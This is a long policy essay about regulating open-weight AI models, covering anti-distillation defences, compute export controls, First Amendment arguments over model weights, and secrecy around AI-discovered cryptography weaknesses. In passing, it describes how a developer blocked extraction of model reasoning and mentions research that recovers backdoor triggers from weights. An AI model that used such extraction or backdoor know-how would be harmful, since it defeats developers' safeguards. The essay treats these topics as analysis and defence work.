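In September, Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models, linked to suspected distillation, to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from architectural changes. Dean Ball also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, even though his employer, OpenAI, competes with Moonshot.

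Closed developers have their own defences. Zhou describes how Anthropic stopped users from altering the record of a conversation to draw out reasoning, prevented older models from reading newer models' reasoning, and trained a system to detect bulk extraction. The company also cut suspects' quotas, banned tens of thousands of accounts and charged for some malicious requests that returned nothing useful. Anthropic says these measures reduced the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applied to accounts, the measures could still wrongly flag up to 10,000 of 10 million honest accounts.

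The defences seem to have slowed some Chinese developers. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, based on unnamed sources, the defences partly explain why Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and they also slowed Moonshot. But Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta instead. One company's defences can therefore shift distillation to other companies' models, and Anthropic has asked other providers to adopt similar defences.

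These measures look more promising than a licence for weights, because they act on the answers that distillers collect. They also harm fewer bystanders than the June order, which shut out every customer. None of them would work for a published model, since anyone could run it privately and collect as many answers as their chips could produce.

### Where controls can still work

In a debate about open weights, Joe Khawam makes the best case for keeping export controls. According to Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, he accepts that controls on the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles, but thinks controls can meaningfully reduce risks at particular chokepoints, such as the supply of computing power and the services that help users customise models. He expects open models to remain widely available whatever the United States does, and wants the government to work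 out what its tools can do before the next crisis.

These chokepoints are easier to control than files because a seller deals with the customer over time. A cloud company can ask who is renting its chips and stop the service if the answer turns out to be false. A firm that fine-tunes models for clients can refuse a foreign military. Such controls do little against someone running a small model at home, but running a large model takes a lot of hardware, and training a new one takes far more.

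The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tests this approach. Chinese companies had been able to avoid US export controls by renting advanced Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them. Operators now need a licence to provide such companies with more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), operators already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case.

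One of the unnamed sources in the Reuters report expects GLM-5.5 to be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another says the time between Moonshot's major releases, usually six months, could grow to a year or more if the company loses all its overseas computing power. Both forecasts date from the first weeks of the rule. Moonshot has been looking for computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

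Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation and limiting computing power affect different stages of development. Blocking distillation should slow updates to existing models sooner, because developers use other models' answers mainly in post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks. Limits on computing power should do more to delay the next generation, which needs a very large initial training run.

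Supporters of controls also argue that free release undoes the restrictions on chips. Those restrictions are meant to stop a country from training powerful models, but its developers can download a published model without having to train it. Meta reports using about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which it published in 2024. That is nearly twice the estimate for the largest models Chinese developers had released by 2026.

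The example also shows the limits of the argument. Chinese developers have since trained better models than Llama 3.1 with less computation, so its weights soon lost much of their value to them. They also still need chips to run and improve a downloaded model. The argument would be much stronger if an American company published a model well ahead of anything available in China, but at present American companies such as Cursor are building on Chinese weights.

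### What is a delay worth?

An export control that doesn't stop a technology can still be useful if it delays it. Suppose an open developer releases a model every six months, and each one is five months behind the closed frontier on release day. The lag grows to 11 months by the next release, so it averages eight months. If the interval between releases doubles to a year, the average lag rises to 11 months. Doubling the interval therefore adds three months to the average lag, and less if another open developer publishes a good model in the meantime.

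A three-month delay would help more against software flaws, which companies can fix quickly, than against biological threats. It would also make legitimate users wait longer for cheaper and better models. A limit on computing power slows harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

According to an August essay in Just Security, export controls can slow a country down and do it real harm, particularly when they cover chipmaking equipment, but they probably can no longer determine who leads in AI. Their effect will depend partly on how soon China can replace American chips. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its processors, and the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, the overseas computing rule will delay Chinese developers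 less with each new generation of models.

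## Does free speech law protect the publication of weights?

An export control that stopped people from publishing weights might be unconstitutional even if it worked. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and the signatories of the 2024 joint letter thought controls on published weights might violate it. No court appears to have decided whether weights are speech. The closest precedents concern encryption software, and they help advocates of open models less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests.

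### The rules on speech, function and licences

American courts separate what people express from what they do. When an act involves both, the level of protection depends on which part the government is trying to control. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of David O'Brien, who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government wanted people to keep their cards and was not punishing his message.

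A law that restricts speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most such laws fail. The test from O'Brien's case is a form of intermediate scrutiny, under which the government wins much more often. It requires a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law may restrict expression no more than necessary. A ban on publishing models that criticise the president would face strict scrutiny, but the argument for the O'Brien test is stronger for a ban on models that can break into power stations, because the worry is what the model can do.

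A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. Courts distrust prior restraints even more than later punishment, because they let officials suppress speech before the public can judge it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would damage national security. But the doctrine covers only speech, so requiring a drug company to get permission before it sells a new medicine is not a prior restraint.

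### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish the source code or his academic paper about it. He sued, and a district court held that both were speech. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed, two to one. The majority said that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, partly because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The ruling did not cover machine-readable object code.

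That opinion is not binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government then settled and let Bernstein post his paper and code before those judges could rule, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). Other judges may still find the opinion's reasoning persuasive, and several have cited it.

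The joint letter hosted by the Open Source Initiative quotes the opinion in a footnote and correctly marks it as withdrawn. CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026) instead treats the same Ninth Circuit opinion as settled law, and argues that the government may not control AI models because they are code and code is speech. This would not follow even if the opinion were binding, because the panel held only that some source code is speech.

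*Junger v. Daley* is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because people use it to share ideas about programming. The court sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules, called for intermediate scrutiny, and said that judges should consider what the software can do.

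*Universal City Studios v. Corley* went further against publication. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order forbidding him to post it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. The trial judge had rejected the argument that such an order was pointless when copies were all over the internet. The joint letter does not mention *Corley*. The ruling is awkward for its signatories because they want policy to depend on marginal risk, and the court allowed a ban on posting a program that anyone could find.

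A later dispute over 3D-printed guns is even closer to the question of weights, because the State Department treated posting the design files online as an export. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit let the department keep the files offline while the lawsuit continued, without deciding whether they were speech. One judge dissented and, as Rozenshtein notes, cited *Corley*.

### The argument for protecting weights

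Advocates start from *Junger* and *Corley*, which established that code can be expression. Weights are not source code, so advocates need a reason to extend the principle. Paradis (2024) gives the most developed one in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He distinguishes a model's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. Courts have generally applied intermediate scrutiny to limits on sharing instructions. But a language model's weights encode a huge body of human speech that the developer selected and arranged, so Paradis thinks limits on creating or sharing them should face strict scrutiny.

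Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 social media case in which the Supreme Court said that selecting and presenting other people's speech can itself be expressive, even when algorithms do the sorting. He sees the choice of training text as the same kind of editorial judgement. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer political questions very differently from one trained on MSNBC. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, makes a similar argument about models' outputs and adds that developers make expressive choices when they set a model's goals and guardrails.

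The comparison with an editor only partly works. A model's users never see the training text the way newspaper readers see the articles an editor chose, and nobody could choose trillions of tokens one by one. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *NetChoice*, suggested in a separate opinion that using AI to moderate content might weaken the link between the result and any person's protected choice. Paradis's argument is more convincing for traits that developers deliberately train into a model, such as its political tone, than for the rest of what the weights contain.

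Publishing weights communicates research. Other scientists can use them to check a published finding or to find something the developer missed, as the Bank of England researchers did when they looked for hidden racial bias in Google's Gemma. Readers of a paper about the inside of a model have to take a lot on trust if they can't examine the model themselves.

If publishing weights is speech, requiring a licence before publication is a prior restraint. An export rule that covered public websites would also stop a researcher from publishing to other Americans. EFF, which represented Bernstein, argued in June 2026 that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption, but it conceded that the models "raise new questions". Anthropic's models were a weaker example than Snuffle because the company was selling access to them and did not plan to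 publish the weights.

### The argument against

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the argument fails at its first step. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas people use weights to make a computer do something. In his example of a toy model, anyone who knows a little Python can follow the source code, but even an expert can't tell what the weights, a list of numbers, mean without running the model or analysing it by computer.

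He also answers the point about research with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. A padlock is not speech, even though the best way to explain a new one may be to let someone take it apart. Everything conveys information about itself, so if that were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover every machine. Advocates of protecting weights therefore need to show more than that scientists learn from them.

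Paradis replies that nobody can read the surface of a CD either, yet the law protects the music on it, and music need not state any idea. This is a good answer to the claim that speech must be readable in its raw form. But a CD player reproduces the song the musician recorded, while a model answers questions its developer never saw and may contradict itself between answers. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that such answers are not well understood as communication from one human to another. In *Speech Certainty* (2025), Austin and Levy would likewise deny protection to speech that the speaker does not know he has said.

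Research since 2024 has weakened part of Rozenshtein's case. Khilar's study of backdoors, for instance, recovered parts of secret triggers from the weights without running the models. But Rozenshtein's main argument is about running models, which is why most people download them. Calling the weights "data" doesn't answer that argument, because changing the weights changes what the computer does.

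Lawyers disagree about which part of a model has the stronger claim to protection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which nearly reverses Paradis's ranking.

Rozenshtein's position is narrower than his title may suggest. He would protect research papers and human-readable source code, and he generally supports open models. He accepts that some limits on weights could violate the rights of users, just as a ban on selling a video game would be unconstitutional even if its object code is not speech. But he doubts that this argument helps much in practice, because most people use models through hosted services and don't need the weights.

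### Three kinds of release

Suppose a paper prints the weights of a tiny model that predicts whether borrowers will default:

risk score = 0.6 × missed payments − 0.1 × years in current job

Each weight is a finding that a reader can understand and dispute. Requiring a licence to publish this paper would be a prior restraint under either side's theory, since Rozenshtein's also protects academic work. The example does not extend to a model like Kimi K3, because its weights would fill 560 million pages at 5,000 numbers a page and nobody would learn anything by reading them.

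Suppose a university releases a large language model with a paper, the training code and the weights, and the government restricts only the weights. Advocates of open models would say that this stops other scientists from checking the work, and Rozenshtein would say that the weights are the padlock. A court that followed *Junger* and *Corley* would probably find some expression in the release and apply intermediate scrutiny. The outcome would then depend on evidence. Officials with test results showing that this model could do serious new harm would have a good chance of winning. A rule for every model above a certain size would be harder to defend, because it would restrict many harmless releases.

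Finally, suppose a company posts a model for businesses to download and use for customer service, without a research paper. The commercial motive does not remove protection, since books sold for profit are protected too. But the company conveys very little about science, so the argument from research is weak. Paradis would still apply strict scrutiny because the model is made from speech. Other advocates would base their case on users, who write with the model and get information from it. The government could reply that they can use a hosted model instead, though the loss of Fable in June 2026 showed how quickly hosted access can disappear.

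| Release | Paradis's view of the weights | Rozenshtein's view of the weights | Most likely approach in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper that prints a small predictive model | Protected as far as scientific data is | Protected as part of academic research | Strict scrutiny of any limit on the paper |
| Research release of a large language model | Pure speech | Mostly functional, unlike the paper and code | Intermediate scrutiny, decided on evidence of risk |
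| Commercial download of a language model | Pure speech | Functional, though users may have rights | Intermediate scrutiny at most, unless the rule targets what the model says |

Paradis limits his theory to language models and assumes that a model of protein folding gets only whatever protection scientific data gets. Oddly, a chatbot that is good at hacking would therefore have more protection than a harmless protein model. He thinks the government could still respond to dangerous models, because courts have sometimes upheld laws under strict scrutiny when national security was at stake, and lawmakers could restrict dangerous uses.

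### Licensing with safeguards for speech

The government's reason for a restriction may matter more than any general theory of whether weights are speech. Officials with the power to refuse a licence for a model that is too good at hacking may be tempted to use that power against a model whose politics they dislike. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that a future administration could punish a company whose model it considers "too woke" or biased. It cites Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, who has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

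Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections, even though nobody knows whether weights are speech. He thinks the government's only realistic tool for now is the export control system, which lets it restrict models with few checks. Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update* quotes him as saying that neither outcome of a court battle is appealing. If the government won, it would keep a power with few limits. If it lost, it could not regulate the release of weights at all in the near term, and Congress might lose interest in writing a better law.

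The Supreme Court has already worked out what a licensing scheme for speech needs. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it struck down a state system of film censorship and set out procedural safeguards. Other cases require clear standards. Applied to weights, these rules would mean that:

- the law states in advance what makes a model too dangerous to publish, such as a defined result on a hacking test;
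- the agency decides within a short, fixed time;
- an agency that wants to stop publication goes to court and proves its case, so the developer does not have to sue;
- the court rules quickly.

The panel ruled for Bernstein in large part because the export rules lacked these protections at the time. The order against Fable would also have failed most of these requirements. It took effect at once, without a published standard or a deadline, and the export statute exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review. Since Bernstein's case, the Supreme Court has held that a permit scheme unrelated to the content of speech does not need all of the *Freedman* procedures, so a court might demand less of a purely technical test for weights.

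Deadlines are harder to apply to weights than to films. If the agency has 30 days and a proper test for biological risks takes 60, automatic approval at the deadline could release a model that nobody can recall, while automatic refusal would let officials censor a model by delaying. A reasonable compromise would let a judge extend the deadline when the agency shows a specific danger. Evidence about weapons may also be secret, which would make it harder for a developer to challenge. Even so, Vagle's approach is sensible because it protects developers from arbitrary refusals whether or not a court decides that weights are speech.

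Developers also have a First Amendment argument that doesn't depend on whether weights count as speech. The government may not punish a company for its public statements. EFF reports that a court temporarily blocked the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which EFF considers retaliation for such statements. A developer refused a licence because of what it had said publicly could make the same claim.

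### The protection for informational materials

Congress has also protected some exchanges of information by statute. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The act's Berman Amendment bars the president from using that power to block the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings, in any format. In 2020 two federal courts relied on it when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok.

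Legion LegalTech invoked the provision in its June 2026 lawsuit over the Fable order. The Harvard Law Review calls it arguable that Fable and its answers are informational materials. But the order relied on the separate export control statute, which has no such limit. The Treasury also reads the provision as covering only material that already exists, and a model's answers don't exist until a customer asks for them. Legion dropped the case before a judge considered the claim.

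Published weights fit the provision better than a hosted model because the file is complete before anyone downloads it. The government could still argue that weights are software, not information. In 2024 it used powers based on the same emergency statute to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. The provision also has an exception for exports controlled on certain national security grounds, so it might not help an American developer whose weights the Commerce Department had listed.

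The exemption for informational materials in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act could matter more for Chinese models, because it also covers imports, and its exception for export-controlled items applies only to exports. The supply-chain powers that the Commerce Department considered using against Chinese open models in 2025 rest on this act. An American company that wanted to keep downloading Kimi could therefore argue that the act gives the president no power to stop it. Congress could get around this by passing a separate law, but the First Amendment would still apply.

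### What a court would have to decide

Courts can't settle the question yet because American developers don't need a licence to publish weights and therefore have no restriction to challenge. If the government imposed one, a court would first have to decide whether publishing weights is expression, or whether restricting them burdens the speech of people who use the model. If neither were true, the First Amendment challenge would largely end.

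If the answer to either question were yes, the judges would have to decide whether the rule targeted the content of the model's output or the model's capabilities, which would largely determine the level of scrutiny. They would then examine the evidence of danger and ask whether a narrower rule would have worked. If the rule required a licence, they would also have to decide which of the *Freedman* safeguards it needed.

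Foreign developers operating abroad, such as Chinese companies, generally can't claim First Amendment rights, but their American users can claim a right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In January 2025, however, the Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and gave considerable weight to the government's judgement about national security.

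Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. In the TikTok case, the Court upheld a law that Congress had passed after looking at evidence, for a stated reason unrelated to what users said. This suggests that a similar law on open-weight models could survive. A secret letter to one developer would be much harder to defend.

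Judges may also avoid deciding whether weights are speech. In 2025, the first court to face a similar question about chatbots said it was "not prepared" to call a language model's output speech at that stage, and the case settled (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). A judge could do the same with weights, or could assume that the First Amendment applies, as in the TikTok case, and rule on the evidence. Either way, the judge could settle whether one restriction is lawful and leave developers unsure about the next.

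## What is the case against legally required secrecy?

A secrecy requirement can go further than an export control by forbidding a developer, researcher or official to share information with anyone. The case against legally required secrecy is strong for government standards and decisions, mixed for research findings, and almost nonexistent for weights that a company never meant to publish.

### Guarding weights against theft

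Lawmakers have begun to ask how developers protect closed weights from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to describe publicly how they secure unreleased weights. Developers that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice promise to protect their most capable models until they publish or delete the weights. The code exempts a model if a more capable one is already available for download, much as the AI Diffusion Rule did.

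Both rules leave the developer free to publish, but a general duty to keep weights secret would prohibit publication. A duty to prevent people from modifying a model could have the same effect, because a developer can't stop people from modifying copies they have downloaded. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of very large models to protect them against theft and unsafe modification. Advocates of open models feared that the bill would deter publication, although parts of the bill applied only to copies the developer still controlled.

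Civil society groups do not appear to object to securing closed weights. The 2024 joint letter opposed limits on publication, and theft brings few of the benefits its signatories wanted, since a thief has little reason to share a model with auditors or start-ups. A badly written security law could still do damage. If it treated all outside access to the weights as a leak, developers might refuse auditors the white-box access they need. If it covered models no better than those anyone can already download, small companies would have to pay to guard them.

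### The Progressive case

A finding is harder to keep secret than a set of files, because someone else can discover it independently. American law nevertheless tries to keep findings secret in one field, the design of nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about it is what lawyers call "born secret", which means it is secret from the moment it exists unless the government declassifies it, even if a private citizen worked it out from public sources.

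In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, pieced together the principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The government sued, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, imposed a prior restraint, barring publication. Warren feared that the article could help a country get a hydrogen bomb sooner and that nobody could undo a mistaken decision to allow publication, though he did not think it would let anyone build a bomb at home. The government supported its case partly with statements that the magazine's editors were not allowed to read.

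The order lasted about six months. During that time, secret weapons reports turned up on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, where officials had put them by mistake. In September another Wisconsin publication printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

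The case shows how hard it is to suppress something that outsiders can work out, but not that publishing dangerous findings is safe. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, but building one also takes plutonium or enriched uranium and an industry to shape it. Someone who learns of an unrepaired software flaw may need only a computer to exploit it. Secrecy about software can therefore prevent more harm while it lasts, even though it is harder to maintain.

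### Cryptography research around 1980

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, had little competition from academics. In 1977, after academics began publishing on encryption, an NSA employee warned an engineers' association that presenting such work at international meetings might break the arms export rules. In 1978, the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, was trying to patent. It lifted the order within months, after protests.

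The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Authors could ignore any changes the NSA asked for. Davida, who sat on the group, opposed even this voluntary review.

Some discoveries from the period did stay secret. While designing an American encryption standard in 1974, IBM researchers found a powerful method of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the standard against it and agreed with the NSA to keep the method quiet. Academics rediscovered and published it around 1990, and showed that it weakened several other ciphers. Secrecy kept the method from many attackers for about 16 years, but it also kept designers elsewhere from defending against it. In Britain, a mathematician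 at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ secretly devised the encryption method now called RSA in 1973, and three researchers at MIT reinvented it only four years later.

### The dispute of December 2026

AI models have begun to make discoveries of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to find attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic published both attacks in July because neither affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at attacking encryption, because the world is still choosing its next standards. His exception was the possibility that AI breaks every hard problem that encryption could be based on.

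On 30 November, Anthropic published further work on the mathematics behind two new encryption standards. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that a newly formed group of cryptographers assessed the findings. One member said the attack would take an unrealistic amount of computing power. Another, Christopher Peikert, thought a related family of designs looked more secure as a result. Publishing the work let outsiders explain how small the practical threat was.

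Other findings have stayed secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.

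Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to move to those standards faster. The agency did not say which existing systems were at risk (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the methods behind most secure connections on the web (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

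The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). But HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* says small teams could continue if they coordinated closely with the agency. It adds that, according to the Financial Times, the request followed a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published. The companies announced no pause and argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

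*The Case for Open AI Models* cites Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports delaying the disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, because defenders may need time to assess and fix those systems, but opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and Goldwasser thinks nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though its interests do not obviously favour either side of this dispute.

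Goldwasser's distinction is sound, but her argument doesn't fully answer the case for a pause. If only two companies have models that can find these weaknesses, a pause of some months might give defenders more time before anyone finds the next one. The benefit would depend on how far behind other developers are. Open models have lately trailed closed ones by about four to seven months in hacking, and their lag in cryptography could be shorter or longer. Anthropic and OpenAI can add safeguards against customers using their models to attack encryption, but nobody could enforce such safeguards on a similarly capable open model. A pause by two American companies would also leave defenders worse off if a foreign laboratory kept going and told nobody.

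The NSA both reads foreign communications and helps defend systems against attack. Its spying may benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about, so outsiders have some reason to be wary when it asks for control over who studies such weaknesses. In this case, it publicly urged people to replace the weak systems, which suggests that it was putting defence first.

Two rival companies reported their findings and withheld the details voluntarily, as far as the public record shows. This weakens the argument that a legal duty is necessary, though a less cooperative developer might have behaved differently.

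### What a delay can protect

Software security already depends on temporary secrecy. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, usually gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days so that customers can install the fix. The deadline also protects the public from companies that would rather hide a flaw than fix it.

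Even short-term secrecy can be hard to maintain. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses. Technology companies prepared repairs in secret and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw in August, but the details leaked on 21 July, after other researchers had guessed them. The secrecy had still lasted long enough for the companies to prepare repairs.

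Replacing encryption takes much longer than repairing a program. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the deadline for federal agencies is 2030. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca helps to show what secrecy can achieve in the meantime. Data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how many years the data must stay private, *y* is how many years the move to new encryption will take, and *z* is how many years attackers need before they can break the old kind.

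Suppose an organisation needs three years to move to new encryption. Attackers could exploit a weakness in its current encryption in one year if researchers publish it, or in four if they keep it secret (these numbers are invented). Publication would expose a password that is useful only for a day, but secrecy would protect it because the organisation would finish moving before attackers could exploit the weakness. A medical record that must stay private for 20 years is at risk either way, because a record encrypted just before the move would need protection until year 23. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Secrecy can't save long-lived data they have already copied, though it might delay when they can read it.

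Officials can reduce the harm of secrecy by telling people what to do without explaining how the attack works. The NSA did this in its advisory, which told organisations to list the encryption they use and start replacing it. But outsiders then have to take the urgency on trust. They can check Anthropic's published claims about the new standards, but not the claims about the old ones. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, provided some independent support by confirming that there had been a new and valid discovery.

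### What the August 2026 framework keeps confidential

Secrecy about government decisions raises a different problem because it withholds the information people need to judge the government's conduct. Commerce did not publish its June order against Anthropic's models, for example, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg obtained the letter four days later, according to the Harvard Law Review. Just Security complained that private directives leave industry and the public "in the dark" about the threat.

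Ten days before that order, President Trump signed a broader one on testing powerful models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, told officials to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. It also stated that nothing in that part authorised requiring a licence to release a model.

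The White House finished the framework by the start of August but declined to publish it, even though the order had classified the measurements and not the framework. An official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

| Part of the process | What the public knows | What the government keeps confidential |
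|---|---|---|
| Which models count | The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials | The tests and the threshold |
| Government access | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | The terms of the framework |
| Trusted partners | Developers and officials choose them together | Their names and the criteria for choosing them |
| Results | Only what a developer or the government chooses to reveal | The rest, including which developers took part |
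| Legal basis | The order refers generally to the Constitution and federal law | The government's internal legal discussion |

The pressure group Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) says it wants the text of the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the framework. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records total 60 pages. The framework itself takes up seven, and another 46 are mostly emails telling AI companies which partners could have early access. The government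 says it drew those partners' names from confidential customer lists.

The government relied partly on the national security exemption, and said that releasing the material could cause grave damage. That claim is surprising because the White House had discussed the framework as unclassified in August, though officials may have classified some or all of it since. The refusal to name partners is easier to defend, because a list of organisations with access to powerful hacking models would be useful to thieves, but that is not a reason to keep the criteria for choosing partners secret.

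### The argument over secret testing

The best reason to keep some tests secret is that developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. Detailed results can also show attackers what to try. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says the framework's practical purpose is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which officials would want to keep private anyway.

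Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that governments test models so that people can trust them, and that nobody can trust a result without knowing the standard and who applied it. Much of the disagreement depends on what the framework is for. A framework that gives intelligence agencies a private head start can work in secret, but the secrecy is much harder to defend when the same process influences which products companies may sell and who gets them first.

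In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups asked the president to publish the framework in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories range politically from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, and at least four had also signed the joint letter of 2024. The groups accept that officials may need to withhold some portions, but want the standards, requirements and structure made public. They also argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while open-source developers had little chance to see it.

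The framework may not cover open models. Protect Democracy describes it as applying to closed models, but nobody outside the process can check this. Developers who plan to publish weights most need to know the rules in advance, because they can't withdraw a model if officials object later.

Secrecy about test results also distorts the debate over marginal risk. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that in June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart still published an assessment of the Chinese open model Kimi K3. If the government publishes the dangers it finds in Chinese open models but not in American closed ones, readers will tend to overestimate how much danger openness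 adds.

Some test results stay hidden even when no formal rule requires secrecy. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a government exercise in October 2024 in which researchers attacked several AI systems. The government never published the report on the exercise.

### Would a time limit and outside review be enough?

For research findings, a time limit on secrecy would meet much of the objection if it depended on how long the repair takes. Ninety days is reasonable for most software but far too short for encryption that banks and hospitals will take years to replace. A fixed limit would be dangerous for a finding about biological weapons with no defence in sight. A better rule would end secrecy unless the agency that wants it can show, at regular intervals, that disclosure would still do serious harm. Someone outside the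 agency and the company should judge this, because both may have reasons to prefer silence.

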